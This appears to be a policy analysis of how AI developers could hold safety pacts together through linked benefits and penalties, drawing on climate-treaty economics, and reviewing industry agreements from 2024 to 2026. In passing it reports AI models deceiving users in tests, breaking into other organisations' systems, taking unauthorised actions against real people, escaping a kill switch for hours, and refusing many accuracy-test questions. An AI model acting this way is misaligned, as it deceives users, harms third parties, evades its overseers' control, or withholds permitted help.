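Side payments take money from some members to attract others, which gives every developer a reason to hold out for payment. A pact could instead offer members something that outsiders cannot have, or penalize outsiders. In the benchmark, a large enough benefit or penalty can hold together a pact of any size. Finding one that large is harder, and so is convincing outsiders that members would withhold the benefit or impose the penalty.

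### How large the benefit has to be

Issue linkage means making a separate benefit or penalty depend on membership in the pact. The benefit is usually a club good, which members can share while keeping everyone else out, like a golf course or a private database. Unlike a side payment, which only moves value from one member to another, a club good can give every member something to lose by leaving without making any of them poorer.

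*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) gives another reason to avoid payments. If three countries agree to split a gain of 300 equally, two of them can do better by taking 110 each and leaving the third with 80. The third can then offer one of those two more than 110, so no division is stable.

In the benchmark, a developer in a pact of *m* members gains (*m* − 1)(*m* − 3)/2 by leaving, so the linked benefit or penalty must be worth at least that much to keep the developer in. The table assumes that the pact includes every developer.

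| Number of developers | Benefit or penalty needed | Payoff when all cooperate | Benefit needed, as a share of each developer's gain from the pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 8 | 33% |
| 5 | 4 | 12.5 | 50% |
| 6 | 7.5 | 18 | 60% |
| 10 | 31.5 | 50 | 78% |

When all six developers cooperate, each gets a payoff of 18, so the linked benefit would have to be worth about two-fifths of that. A penalty of the same size has the advantage that, if it works, every developer joins and none is penalized.

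Farsighted developers would sometimes need a smaller linked benefit to keep a pact together. In the benchmark, a pact of five can hold without any linked benefit, but a pact of six still needs a benefit of 7.5.

A modest standard also needs a smaller linked benefit. If a pact fixes each member's effort at *q*, a member gains (*q* − 1)²/2 by leaving, however many others have signed. A standard of 3 therefore needs a linked benefit of only 2, and with six developers it would achieve 64% of the possible gain. The remaining 36% would take another 5.5 in linked benefits.

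### Linking safety to research

Henk Folmer and colleagues brought issue linkage into environmental economics in 1993, in work on what they called interconnected games. Carraro and Marchiori (2003) write in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that the aim was to help countries with different interests reach a deal. Suppose one developer could give another security advice, at a loss of 1 to itself and a gain of 3 to the recipient, and the recipient could lend computing power on the same terms. Neither would help for nothing, but a deal covering both would leave each of them 2 better off.

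Linking agreements can also discourage free riding. *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1995) proposed tying an environmental agreement, which countries are tempted to leave, to one they want to keep, such as an agreement on joint research. A country that stopped cutting its emissions would still enjoy the cleaner environment, but it would lose access to the other members' research.

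However, players may not want the link, because it can bring more of them into the environmental agreement while shutting some out of the research. Carraro and Marchiori assume that a link requires a unanimous vote, and that players vote for it only if their worst possible outcome with the link is better than their best possible outcome without it.

An example with six benchmark developers shows when such a vote would pass. Suppose all six would join a research club if it were not tied to the pact, and that the club benefits only its members.

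| Worth of the research club to each member | Size of the safety pact without the link | Size with the link | Best payoff without the link | Worst payoff with the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 3 | 4 | 13.1 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |

If the club is worth 5, all six vote for the link and five sign the joint agreement. If it is worth 1.6, the vote fails, even though the link would raise the developers' combined payoff from 66.6 to 81.4. Each developer hopes to be one of the three that would take part in the research and leave the safety effort to others.

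### When exclusion hurts the members

A threat to exclude a free rider works only if the members would carry it out. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, *Back to Kyoto?* (Buchner, Carraro and colleagues, 2002) tested whether Europe, Japan and Russia could bring the country back by also offering to cooperate on research. Their model of the world economy includes a parameter, varied from 0.1 to 1.5, for the extra knowledge that only members of the research agreement receive.

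At 0.66 or more, all four would gain from the joint agreement, and none would leave if that meant losing the research. The United States would gain very little, though. At 0.66, its payoff rises by less than 0.1%.

The weak point was the threat to exclude the United States. Over the period to 2050, Europe, Japan and Russia would not all prefer to carry it out at any value of the parameter. They valued American research more than American emission cuts, and would lose more than the United States if the research cooperation ended. Over the period to 2010, the threat was credible at 0.2 and 0.66 but not at 0.33 or 1. There is no obvious economic reason for that pattern, so the short-term result deserves little weight.

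Tol, Lise and van der Zwaan (2000), in *Technology Diffusion and the Stability of Climate Coalitions*, had already found that countries have less reason to free ride if they would lose access to foreign technology by doing so. Buchner and colleagues credit them with asking whether the threat to withhold technology is credible.

AI developers would face the same difficulty. The outsider they most want in the pact is likely to be a strong developer, whose research they would least like to lose. Excluding a weak developer would be easier, but its absence from the pact would matter less.

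Research cooperation can also make the original problem worse. When Buchner and colleagues modelled replacing the Kyoto targets with research cooperation among the same four, global emissions were about 13% higher in 2010 and 48% higher in 2050. Part of the increase came from dropping the targets, but the research also raised output faster than it made production cleaner. A safety pact that rewarded its members with tools for training better models could similarly speed up the race.

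### Tariffs that pay the countries that impose them

Nordhaus avoids the problem of punishments that hurt the punisher by choosing a penalty that benefits whoever imposes it. Members of his climate club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A small tariff usually benefits the country that levies it, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers.

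In one of his examples, the other rich countries have agreed on a carbon price of $25 a ton and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off. With a 4% tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off, because it would avoid a loss of $15.6 billion from other countries' tariffs and gain $36.7 billion from its own.

Nordhaus then ran the model for 15 regions, with four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%. With no tariff, no region joined at any price.

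| Target carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if every region joins | Tariff needed for all or nearly all of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% |
| $25 | 18% | 3% |
| $50 | 36% | 5% |
| $100 | 72% | Little gain except at the highest tariffs tested |

At a target carbon price of $100, most regions would rather pay the tariff than cut their emissions so deeply. The club then has few members, so outsiders pay the tariff on only a small part of their trade and have even less reason to join. At medium tariffs, the average carbon price achieved is lower with a target of $100 than with one of $50.

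A small club may therefore fail where a large one would succeed. Suppose six benchmark developers consider a fixed standard of 3. Each would gain 2 by abandoning it, and each member can impose a penalty of 0.5 on each outsider. Five members impose 2.5 on the sixth, so it joins. Three members impose only 1.5, so nobody joins them and they soon abandon the standard too. *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) found that a credible threat of sanctions may sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum-participation clause. Here, the clause would require five members.

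The results depend heavily on outsiders not retaliating. Nordhaus assumes they do not, and wants countries to amend trade law to prohibit retaliation. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models two groups of countries and finds that an embargo can stabilise a global agreement in some cases but can be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive in others.

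Outsiders may also join a pact if offered easier terms. Iverson (2024) proposes a climate club with two tiers. The United States and the European Union form the first, and countries in the second avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of the first tier's carbon price. The club would cut emissions four and a half times as much as countries would without coordination, but only a third as much as would be best for the world. An AI pact could likewise set easier terms for followers than for leaders, although this would let followers catch up sooner.

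### The ozone treaty's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known treaty to have used such a threat successfully. It bans trade between members and non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and products that contain them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that members had never had to impose the ban, because the threat had been enough. Outsiders believed the threat because members had their own reason to carry it out, since production of the chemicals could otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty.

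The drafters had also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, but experts decided that this was not feasible. Similarly, a country could block an outsider's AI chatbot, but it could hardly identify every imported program written with the chatbot's help.

The treaty had advantages besides the ban. It had a fund for developing countries, and the companies that made the old chemicals were in the best position to sell the replacements. A developer that delays a powerful model has no such replacement to sell.

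Barrett doubts that broad trade penalties would work as well for climate change. They would have to be severe to change behaviour, but severe threats are less believable. A country that considers the penalties unfair may retaliate. Members may also weaken the treaty's terms to avoid ever having to use the penalties.

The penalties must also apply to members that cheat, or signing becomes a way to avoid both the effort and the penalty. Kyoto's rules required a country that missed its target to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period. But each country's next target needed that country's consent, so it could insist on a generous one and cancel out the punishment.

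### What developers could offer or withhold

Three tests follow from this experience. Members must be able to withhold the benefit from outsiders, it must be valuable enough to make membership worthwhile, and members must be willing to withhold it. The table gives a rough judgement of seven candidate benefits.

| Linked benefit | Can members exclude outsiders? | Is it worth enough? | Would they carry out the threat? |
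|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on threats and vulnerabilities | For a while | Probably not by itself | Not in an emergency |
| Pooled computing power | Yes | Only to followers | Yes |
| Access to chips and cloud services | Only if suppliers or governments help | Yes | Doubtful, as suppliers would lose sales |
| Better insurance or liability terms | Yes, if insurers or lawmakers agree | Possibly | Insurers would, if members are safer |
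| Government contracts | Yes, if governments agree | Probably not to the largest developers | Doubtful, if an outsider has the best model |
| Certification | Yes | Only if customers insist on it | Yes, perhaps too readily |
| Antitrust safe harbour | Yes | Not to a developer that wants to race | Yes |

Threat intelligence is the easiest of these to start with, because sharing technical warnings carries little legal risk. But members could not safely withhold a serious warning from outsiders. If they knew how to hijack an outsider's agents, they would want the outsider to fix the flaw before somebody used those agents to attack members.

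Pooled computing power would attract developers that are short of chips, but it would not keep the leading developers in the pact, because they have their own. Members would gladly withhold it from outsiders, because they would have more to use themselves. It is also the reward most likely to speed up capability development.

Nuclear power offers a precedent for tying insurance to a safety pact. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer takes its ratings into account when it sets premiums. The insurer has a financial reason to charge careless operators more, so the threat of higher premiums is credible. But an insurer can set premiums sensibly only if it can estimate the risk, which is much harder for a new AI model than for a reactor. Lawmakers could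 offer members a cap on liability instead. That might attract more developers, but it would weaken one of the reasons for caution that Zuckerberg cites.

Governments can refuse to buy from outsiders, much as the United States already requires cloud services to pass a security review before federal agencies use them. In 2025, the Pentagon awarded four AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. A large data centre costs far more, so procurement would probably influence small developers more than large ones. Officials would also press for an exception if they believed an outsider had the best model for a military task.

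A certificate open to any developer that passes the tests gives developers a reason to meet the standard, which is what matters for safety, but no particular reason to sign the pact.

A safe harbour from antitrust law would remove one drawback of joining, but a developer that prefers to race has no use for permission to slow down. The safe harbour could still allow members to tie the pact to other benefits that they withhold from outsiders. American courts can treat a joint refusal to deal with a competitor as illegal, especially if the group controls something the competitor needs. Members are therefore most likely to be taken to court over the kind of benefit that is valuable enough to hold a pact together.

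No single benefit except chips is clearly large enough, so developers might combine several. But Carraro and Marchiori mention a 2001 study by Alberto Alesina and colleagues, which found that a coalition covering too many issues may attract few members, because each issue gives somebody a reason to stay out.

### Control of chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes the most ambitious case for leverage over outsiders. It believes that superintelligence built with present methods would cause human extinction, and has proposed an international agreement to halt development until it is safe. Critics object that countries outside the agreement would continue development. MIRI replies that the agreement can work without universal adoption if its members control advanced chips.

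The argument rests on how few companies can make AI chips. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and three companies dominate the supply of the special memory the chips need. If the United States, China and their close allies all took part, MIRI thinks hardly any outside country could produce competitive AI hardware. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

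Members would keep their own chips in monitored data centres and let one another use them for approved purposes. Outsiders would get no chips or cloud access, and members would ban their AI services. If an outsider still approached superintelligence, members would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware. A country that left would have 12 months to help neutralise its own AI data centres.

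Access to chips easily passes the test of value, but MIRI itself raises several objections:

- Researchers could move to countries outside the agreement. MIRI would make it illegal for members' citizens to help with banned research anywhere, and would fund safer jobs for them.
- Better algorithms could reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. MIRI expects it would take a country with few chips many years to cancel out the members' advantage, but also warns that delay makes an agreement harder to enforce.
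- Outsiders' companies could undercut members' companies, which would then lobby against joining. The ban on outsiders' AI services is partly a response to this.
- Monitoring outsiders is expensive, especially while the coalition is small. MIRI expects the large founding members to bear most of the early cost.

The last objection is another free-rider problem, since every country benefits from the monitoring whether or not it helps pay for it. Barrett's doubts about severe penalties also apply, because a nuclear-armed outsider could respond to an attack on its data centres with military force rather than tariffs.

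The plan also assumes that the United States and China have already agreed. Their agreement would achieve much of a pact's purpose, so chips are more useful for bringing in the remaining countries than for starting the coalition. If only the American side took part, it could still slow Chinese labs, but China would have a stronger reason to build its own chip industry.

Withholding new chips would also work slowly. An outsider would still have the chips it already owns, which could remain useful for years, while American developers lead Chinese ones by a matter of months.

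MIRI's proposal is for governments, and developers could not carry it out themselves. Google designs its own chips and rents computing power to rivals, including Anthropic. It could refuse to serve an outsider, but the outsider could go to another supplier, and Google would lose the revenue.

### Withholding safety knowledge

The benefit a pact would most naturally produce is safety research. Withholding it from outsiders would give them a reason to join, but it would also make their models more dangerous, and a disaster caused by an outsider could harm everyone. A climate club doesn't face this trade-off when it taxes an outsider's exports, because the tax doesn't increase the outsider's emissions.

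In the earlier disaster example, five developers are careful, and a sixth races with a 30% chance of causing a disaster in which each of them would lose 10. Suppose the members have a method that would cut that risk to 15%, and the outsider would use it. Withholding the method raises each member's expected loss by 1.5. If the outsider is never going to join, the members gain nothing by withholding the method and would do better to share it. An outsider that foresees this has no reason to join.

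Withholding the method could still be worthwhile if it persuaded outsiders to join often enough. Suppose the outsider would be completely safe as a member, but would never join if it could have the method for free. Sharing the method leaves a 15% risk of disaster. Withholding it leaves a 30% risk if the outsider stays out and none if it joins. The members should therefore withhold the method only if they think this makes the outsider more than 50% likely to join, and few developers could be that confident about a rival.

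Members can reduce the conflict by choosing what to withhold. Warnings, fixes and methods that prevent large accidents protect everyone, so members should share them with outsiders. They could reserve for themselves benefits that mainly save money, such as testing software, engineers' help with installation, or cheaper audits. An outsider could then be equally safe at a higher cost, but it might do less testing to save money, so this approach still carries some risk.

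A safety pact could also give its members information before outsiders receive it. Linux distributors, for example, use a private mailing list to prepare fixes for security flaws before attackers learn of them, and the list's rules limit the secrecy to 14 days. Two weeks' notice would be a modest reward for joining a pact, but a longer delay would leave outsiders exposed for longer.

### Whom the penalties serve

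Critics can fairly say that established companies would use these penalties against newcomers. In 1988, the US Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring. Steel companies had opposed plastic pipes on fire safety grounds and packed a standards meeting with supporters, who voted to keep the pipes out of the national electrical code.

The theory gives some support to this charge. Carraro and Siniscalco found that linking an environmental agreement to research can divide countries into three groups: members, free riders, and countries that want to join but cannot. Members exclude this last group to protect their technological advantage. The link then limits participation, although it was meant to increase it.

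Defenders can answer that a penalty for free riding differs from a barrier to entry, because an outsider can escape the penalty by accepting the same duties as everyone else. That answer is convincing only if the duties are affordable and someone other than the members judges who has met them. A rule requiring every developer to employ 50 safety auditors would apply equally to a large company and a start-up, but only the large company could easily comply.

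It would help if a safety pact exempted developers whose models are well behind the frontier, much as Nordhaus would not expect the poorest countries to join his club until they reached middle income. These developers add little to the danger, and the exemption would let them grow before they had to bear the costs of complying. But they would still face those costs just as they became serious competitors.

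It is also hard to make a penalty both credible and fair. If the members profit from it, outsiders will believe the threat but suspect that profit is its purpose. If it costs the members money, their motives are less suspect, but they may not carry it out. An independent insurer or certifier could partly solve this problem, because it does not compete with the outsiders it charges or refuses. It would also have to be financially independent of the members, which is difficult if they are its main customers.

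## The pacts AI developers have made so far

The pacts AI developers have signed cover testing, warnings and internal controls, and most require little that their members were not already doing. Developers have not yet signed a pacing agreement. The table lists the signed pacts by date, followed by two that companies are still negotiating or planning.

| Arrangement | Members | Main absentees | What it adds | Who checks | Cost of leaving |
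|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI | Most Chinese developers | Each company publishes its own risk limits | Anyone can read the policies | Criticism |
| Frontier Model Forum information sharing (March 2025) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | xAI, Chinese developers | Private warnings about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Nobody outside the forum | Losing the others' warnings |
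| Cross-testing (summer 2025) | OpenAI, Anthropic | Everyone else | A rival tests each company's released models | Both companies published their findings | None, as it was a single exercise |
| Federal review before release (August 2026) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others | Developers of open-weight models | Up to 30 days of government tests | Federal officials | Unknown, as the terms are secret |
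| White House accord (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | Microsoft, Amazon, Chinese developers | An outside audit and a board committee | Auditors that each company hires | Criticism |
| Paris call (November 2026) | Ten companies by Canada's list, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, Chinese developers | Public test results and incident warnings | Unclear | Criticism |
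| Mutual testing contract (under negotiation) | OpenAI, Anthropic | Everyone else | A binding right to test a rival's models | The two companies | Possibly a lawsuit |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Meta and open-source developers, at least at first | Common tests, incident rules and certified auditors | Undecided | Undecided |

### Promises before 2026

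At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk they would not accept from a model. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Each company set its own limit and judged for itself whether a model had reached that limit, so a company with a high limit had promised very little. Several companies missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing their policies.

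Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year, and in March 2025 the forum announced that all six had agreed to share warnings. A member that left would stop receiving the others' warnings, so members have some reason to stay. But outsiders cannot see what members tell one another, so they cannot know whether members leave out embarrassing details.

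In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than Anthropic's models to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of accuracy, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing that team of breaking Anthropic's terms of service. The companies ran the tests despite their commercial rivalry, though neither risked much by taking part.

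The two companies are now negotiating a legally binding version, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Each would let the other look for weaknesses in its commercial models, and both would guarantee not to keep the other's data. Musk has proposed that competing labs test one another's models before release, which would go further. The July attack on Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so a contract limited to commercial models would not have covered that model.

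### Washington's two arrangements

In August 2026, leading AI companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary system of government review for their most powerful models. The administration does not plan to publish the terms. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, a developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, and the developer's staff would reportedly have limited access to it during that time.

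If those reports are right, this is the closest the companies have come to a pacing agreement, because a lab that cannot use its new model for 30 days cannot use it to build the next one during that time. Anthropic's own waiting period, adopted in November, is less than half as long.

However, the system appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nolan points out that these include the Chinese models that worry U.S. officials most. Some observers think the exemption will help followers catch up, because they face fewer obligations. Others fear that customers will prefer government-approved models, which would hurt the exempt developers. Only a small group has seen the terms that would settle whether the exemption helps or hurts outsiders.

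Six companies signed a second agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. (The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Each company promised to:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- bring in an independent auditor or evaluator
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the results

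The document is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). It provides for no penalties or supervising agency and does not require auditors to hold particular qualifications or publish their findings, as Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out.

Its membership is as broad as an American pact's could reasonably be. The signatories include all four leading labs on Berkowitz's list, plus Meta and Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

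The terms were also easy to accept because, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, they did not appear to go much further than the companies' existing commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had already offered outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. *AISN #83* suggested that the most important part might be a promise to meet regularly and set common standards, if it served in practice as the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted.

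CNA (2026) reported that the companies and administration officials set deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The first review would therefore come about four months after the signing. David Robinson, until recently a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" and said that new generations of models now arrive within weeks of one another. At that rate, a company could release several models before its directors held their first review.

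### The Paris call

Governments and companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security on 9 November, at a meeting convened by French president Emmanuel Macron. The French presidency counted executives from seven companies at the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The Canadian prime minister's office named ten companies as signatories, which NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists. Three of them presumably signed without attending.

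Only two of the ten, OpenAI and Anthropic, are usually counted as frontier developers. The others include Mistral AI, Cohere, the video company Synthesia and Hugging Face, the victim of July's attack. BetaKit reported that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. So the Paris call has more company signatories than the White House accord but covers fewer of the developers whose restraint matters most.

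Its terms are somewhat stricter. Signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in a common public repository. They also promised better early warnings of serious incidents, including possible losses of control. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to have a way of shutting them down. Shutting down a model can be difficult. According to Fladgate, an automated kill switch failed on 20 September, and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

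Libnanews (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law specialist at the University of Ottawa, supports everything in the declaration but told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

A recent case supports his view. Over the previous two years, most leading labs had voluntarily submitted major models to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing. In September, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The decision drew criticism and strengthened the case for compulsory testing, but Anthropic faced no penalty.

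### A standards body for three

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body with a more demanding job, and its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) then reported in September that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

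*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) gives the fullest account of the plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to set up an AI safety authority. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. It would also decide how the labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The founders have not decided whether the authority should run tests itself, since the US Commerce Department already has a centre that does so.

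Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have modelled their planned AI standards authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers. FINRA can fine or expel a broker, and expulsion is a serious threat because US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong. No such law would require developers to join the AI authority, and its founders have not set out its enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). A developer could leave and carry on as before, unless customers, insurers or governments insisted on the authority's approval.

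The labs originally wanted federal oversight. According to 李, the White House drafted an order to create a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside the first round of assessments. The standards could apply to them later if their models reached a capability threshold set by the authority. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, had already accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. But Cohere signed the Paris call two months later alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, so it seems to object mainly to its rivals writing the rules.

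### Why Meta and Nvidia resist further controls

Zuckerberg argues that each lab already has enough reason to be careful. He could sign the White House accord without giving up that position because its text says that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). He signed it and called it "a significant positive step".

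Huang told a conference in September that predictions of AI destroying humanity are "not grounded on science" and that making them is irresponsible. He opposes new AI regulations but thinks a lab that cannot contain its experiments should shut down rather than release unsafe products, Fladgate reported.

Huang's remedy would be enough if careless labs always noticed the danger in time and suffered the harm from their own mistakes. But an experiment Hugging Face had no part in led to an attack on the company. Nvidia would lose chip sales in a slowdown, which is a reason to examine Huang's argument carefully, though not to dismiss it.

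### Holding back without a pact

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their work without asking rivals to do the same. In August, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models again and promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). It also cancelled the release of an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had proved adept at lying to users in tests.

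Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

Like Meta's delay of Muse, these pauses are weak evidence of what a developer would sacrifice to benefit others, because OpenAI and Anthropic were responding to incidents involving their own models. The pauses were also short. Two weeks is about a fourteenth of the lead that ChinaTalk estimates American labs have over Chinese ones.

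Anthropic had earlier made longer pauses less likely. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The new policy protects Anthropic from losing its position by pausing alone, but it would work badly if every developer adopted it. Only one developer can have a significant lead over all the others, so at most one would pause, and in a close race none would. If they all adopted the condition quoted on Lawfare, which is to slow down if others near the frontier verifiably do the same, they could slow down together however close the race was.

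The policy is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop a model if it could not keep the model's risks within its limits. The Seoul commitments gave the other signatories no way to penalise such a change.

### How the record compares with the theory

The broad pacts fit the theory's account of modest terms. Suppose five benchmark developers each agreed to make 20% more effort than they would alone. A member would gain only 0.02 by leaving, so a little bad publicity would keep it in, but the pact would achieve only about 10% of the possible gain. If they instead agreed to the effort levels that are best for the group, a member would gain 8 by leaving, 400 times as much. Criticism may therefore be enough to deter developers from leaving the White House accord but far too weak to keep them in a long slowdown.

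The narrower groups also fit, at least roughly. Two companies have tested each other's models and are negotiating a contract to do it again, and three are discussing common tests and certified auditors.

The lack of a pacing agreement is harder to explain. In the benchmark, two or three developers gain from an ambitious pact even if everyone else stays out. The heads of four leading labs endorsed a slower pace in September, yet no two of them have signed an agreement to slow down. Antitrust law is probably part of the reason. Competition may also be so strong that two or three developers would lose too much business to the rest if they slowed down. Each may also be waiting for the government to act, since regulation would bind its competitors too.

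### What else could explain the record

The standards authority has three founders, but this is weak evidence for the predicted limit of three members. Among eight arrangements of different sizes, one was quite likely to have three members by chance. There may also be three founders because the White House dealt with these companies as a group. The limit may not apply to the authority anyway, since it would probably harm outsiders if customers came to require its certificates.

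Shared alarm could have produced many of the same promises without any calculation about free riding. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their models had broken into another organisation's systems. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Nolan. Companies in that position have an obvious reason to publicly sign a safety agreement.

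Government pressure matters too. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed in Washington but not in Paris. They may have found it harder to refuse their own president than the French one, or they may have disliked the stricter terms on publishing results. The host and the terms both changed, so the comparison cannot show which mattered. Microsoft does not easily fit either explanation, because it attended the Washington meeting without signing and later signed in Paris.

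It is also too early to know which of the new promises will last. When the companies met on 3 December, none of the accord's deadlines had passed, the Paris call was less than a month old, and the standards authority was still a plan. The theory mainly concerns whether members stay once leaving becomes profitable, and the companies have hardly had time to face that choice.
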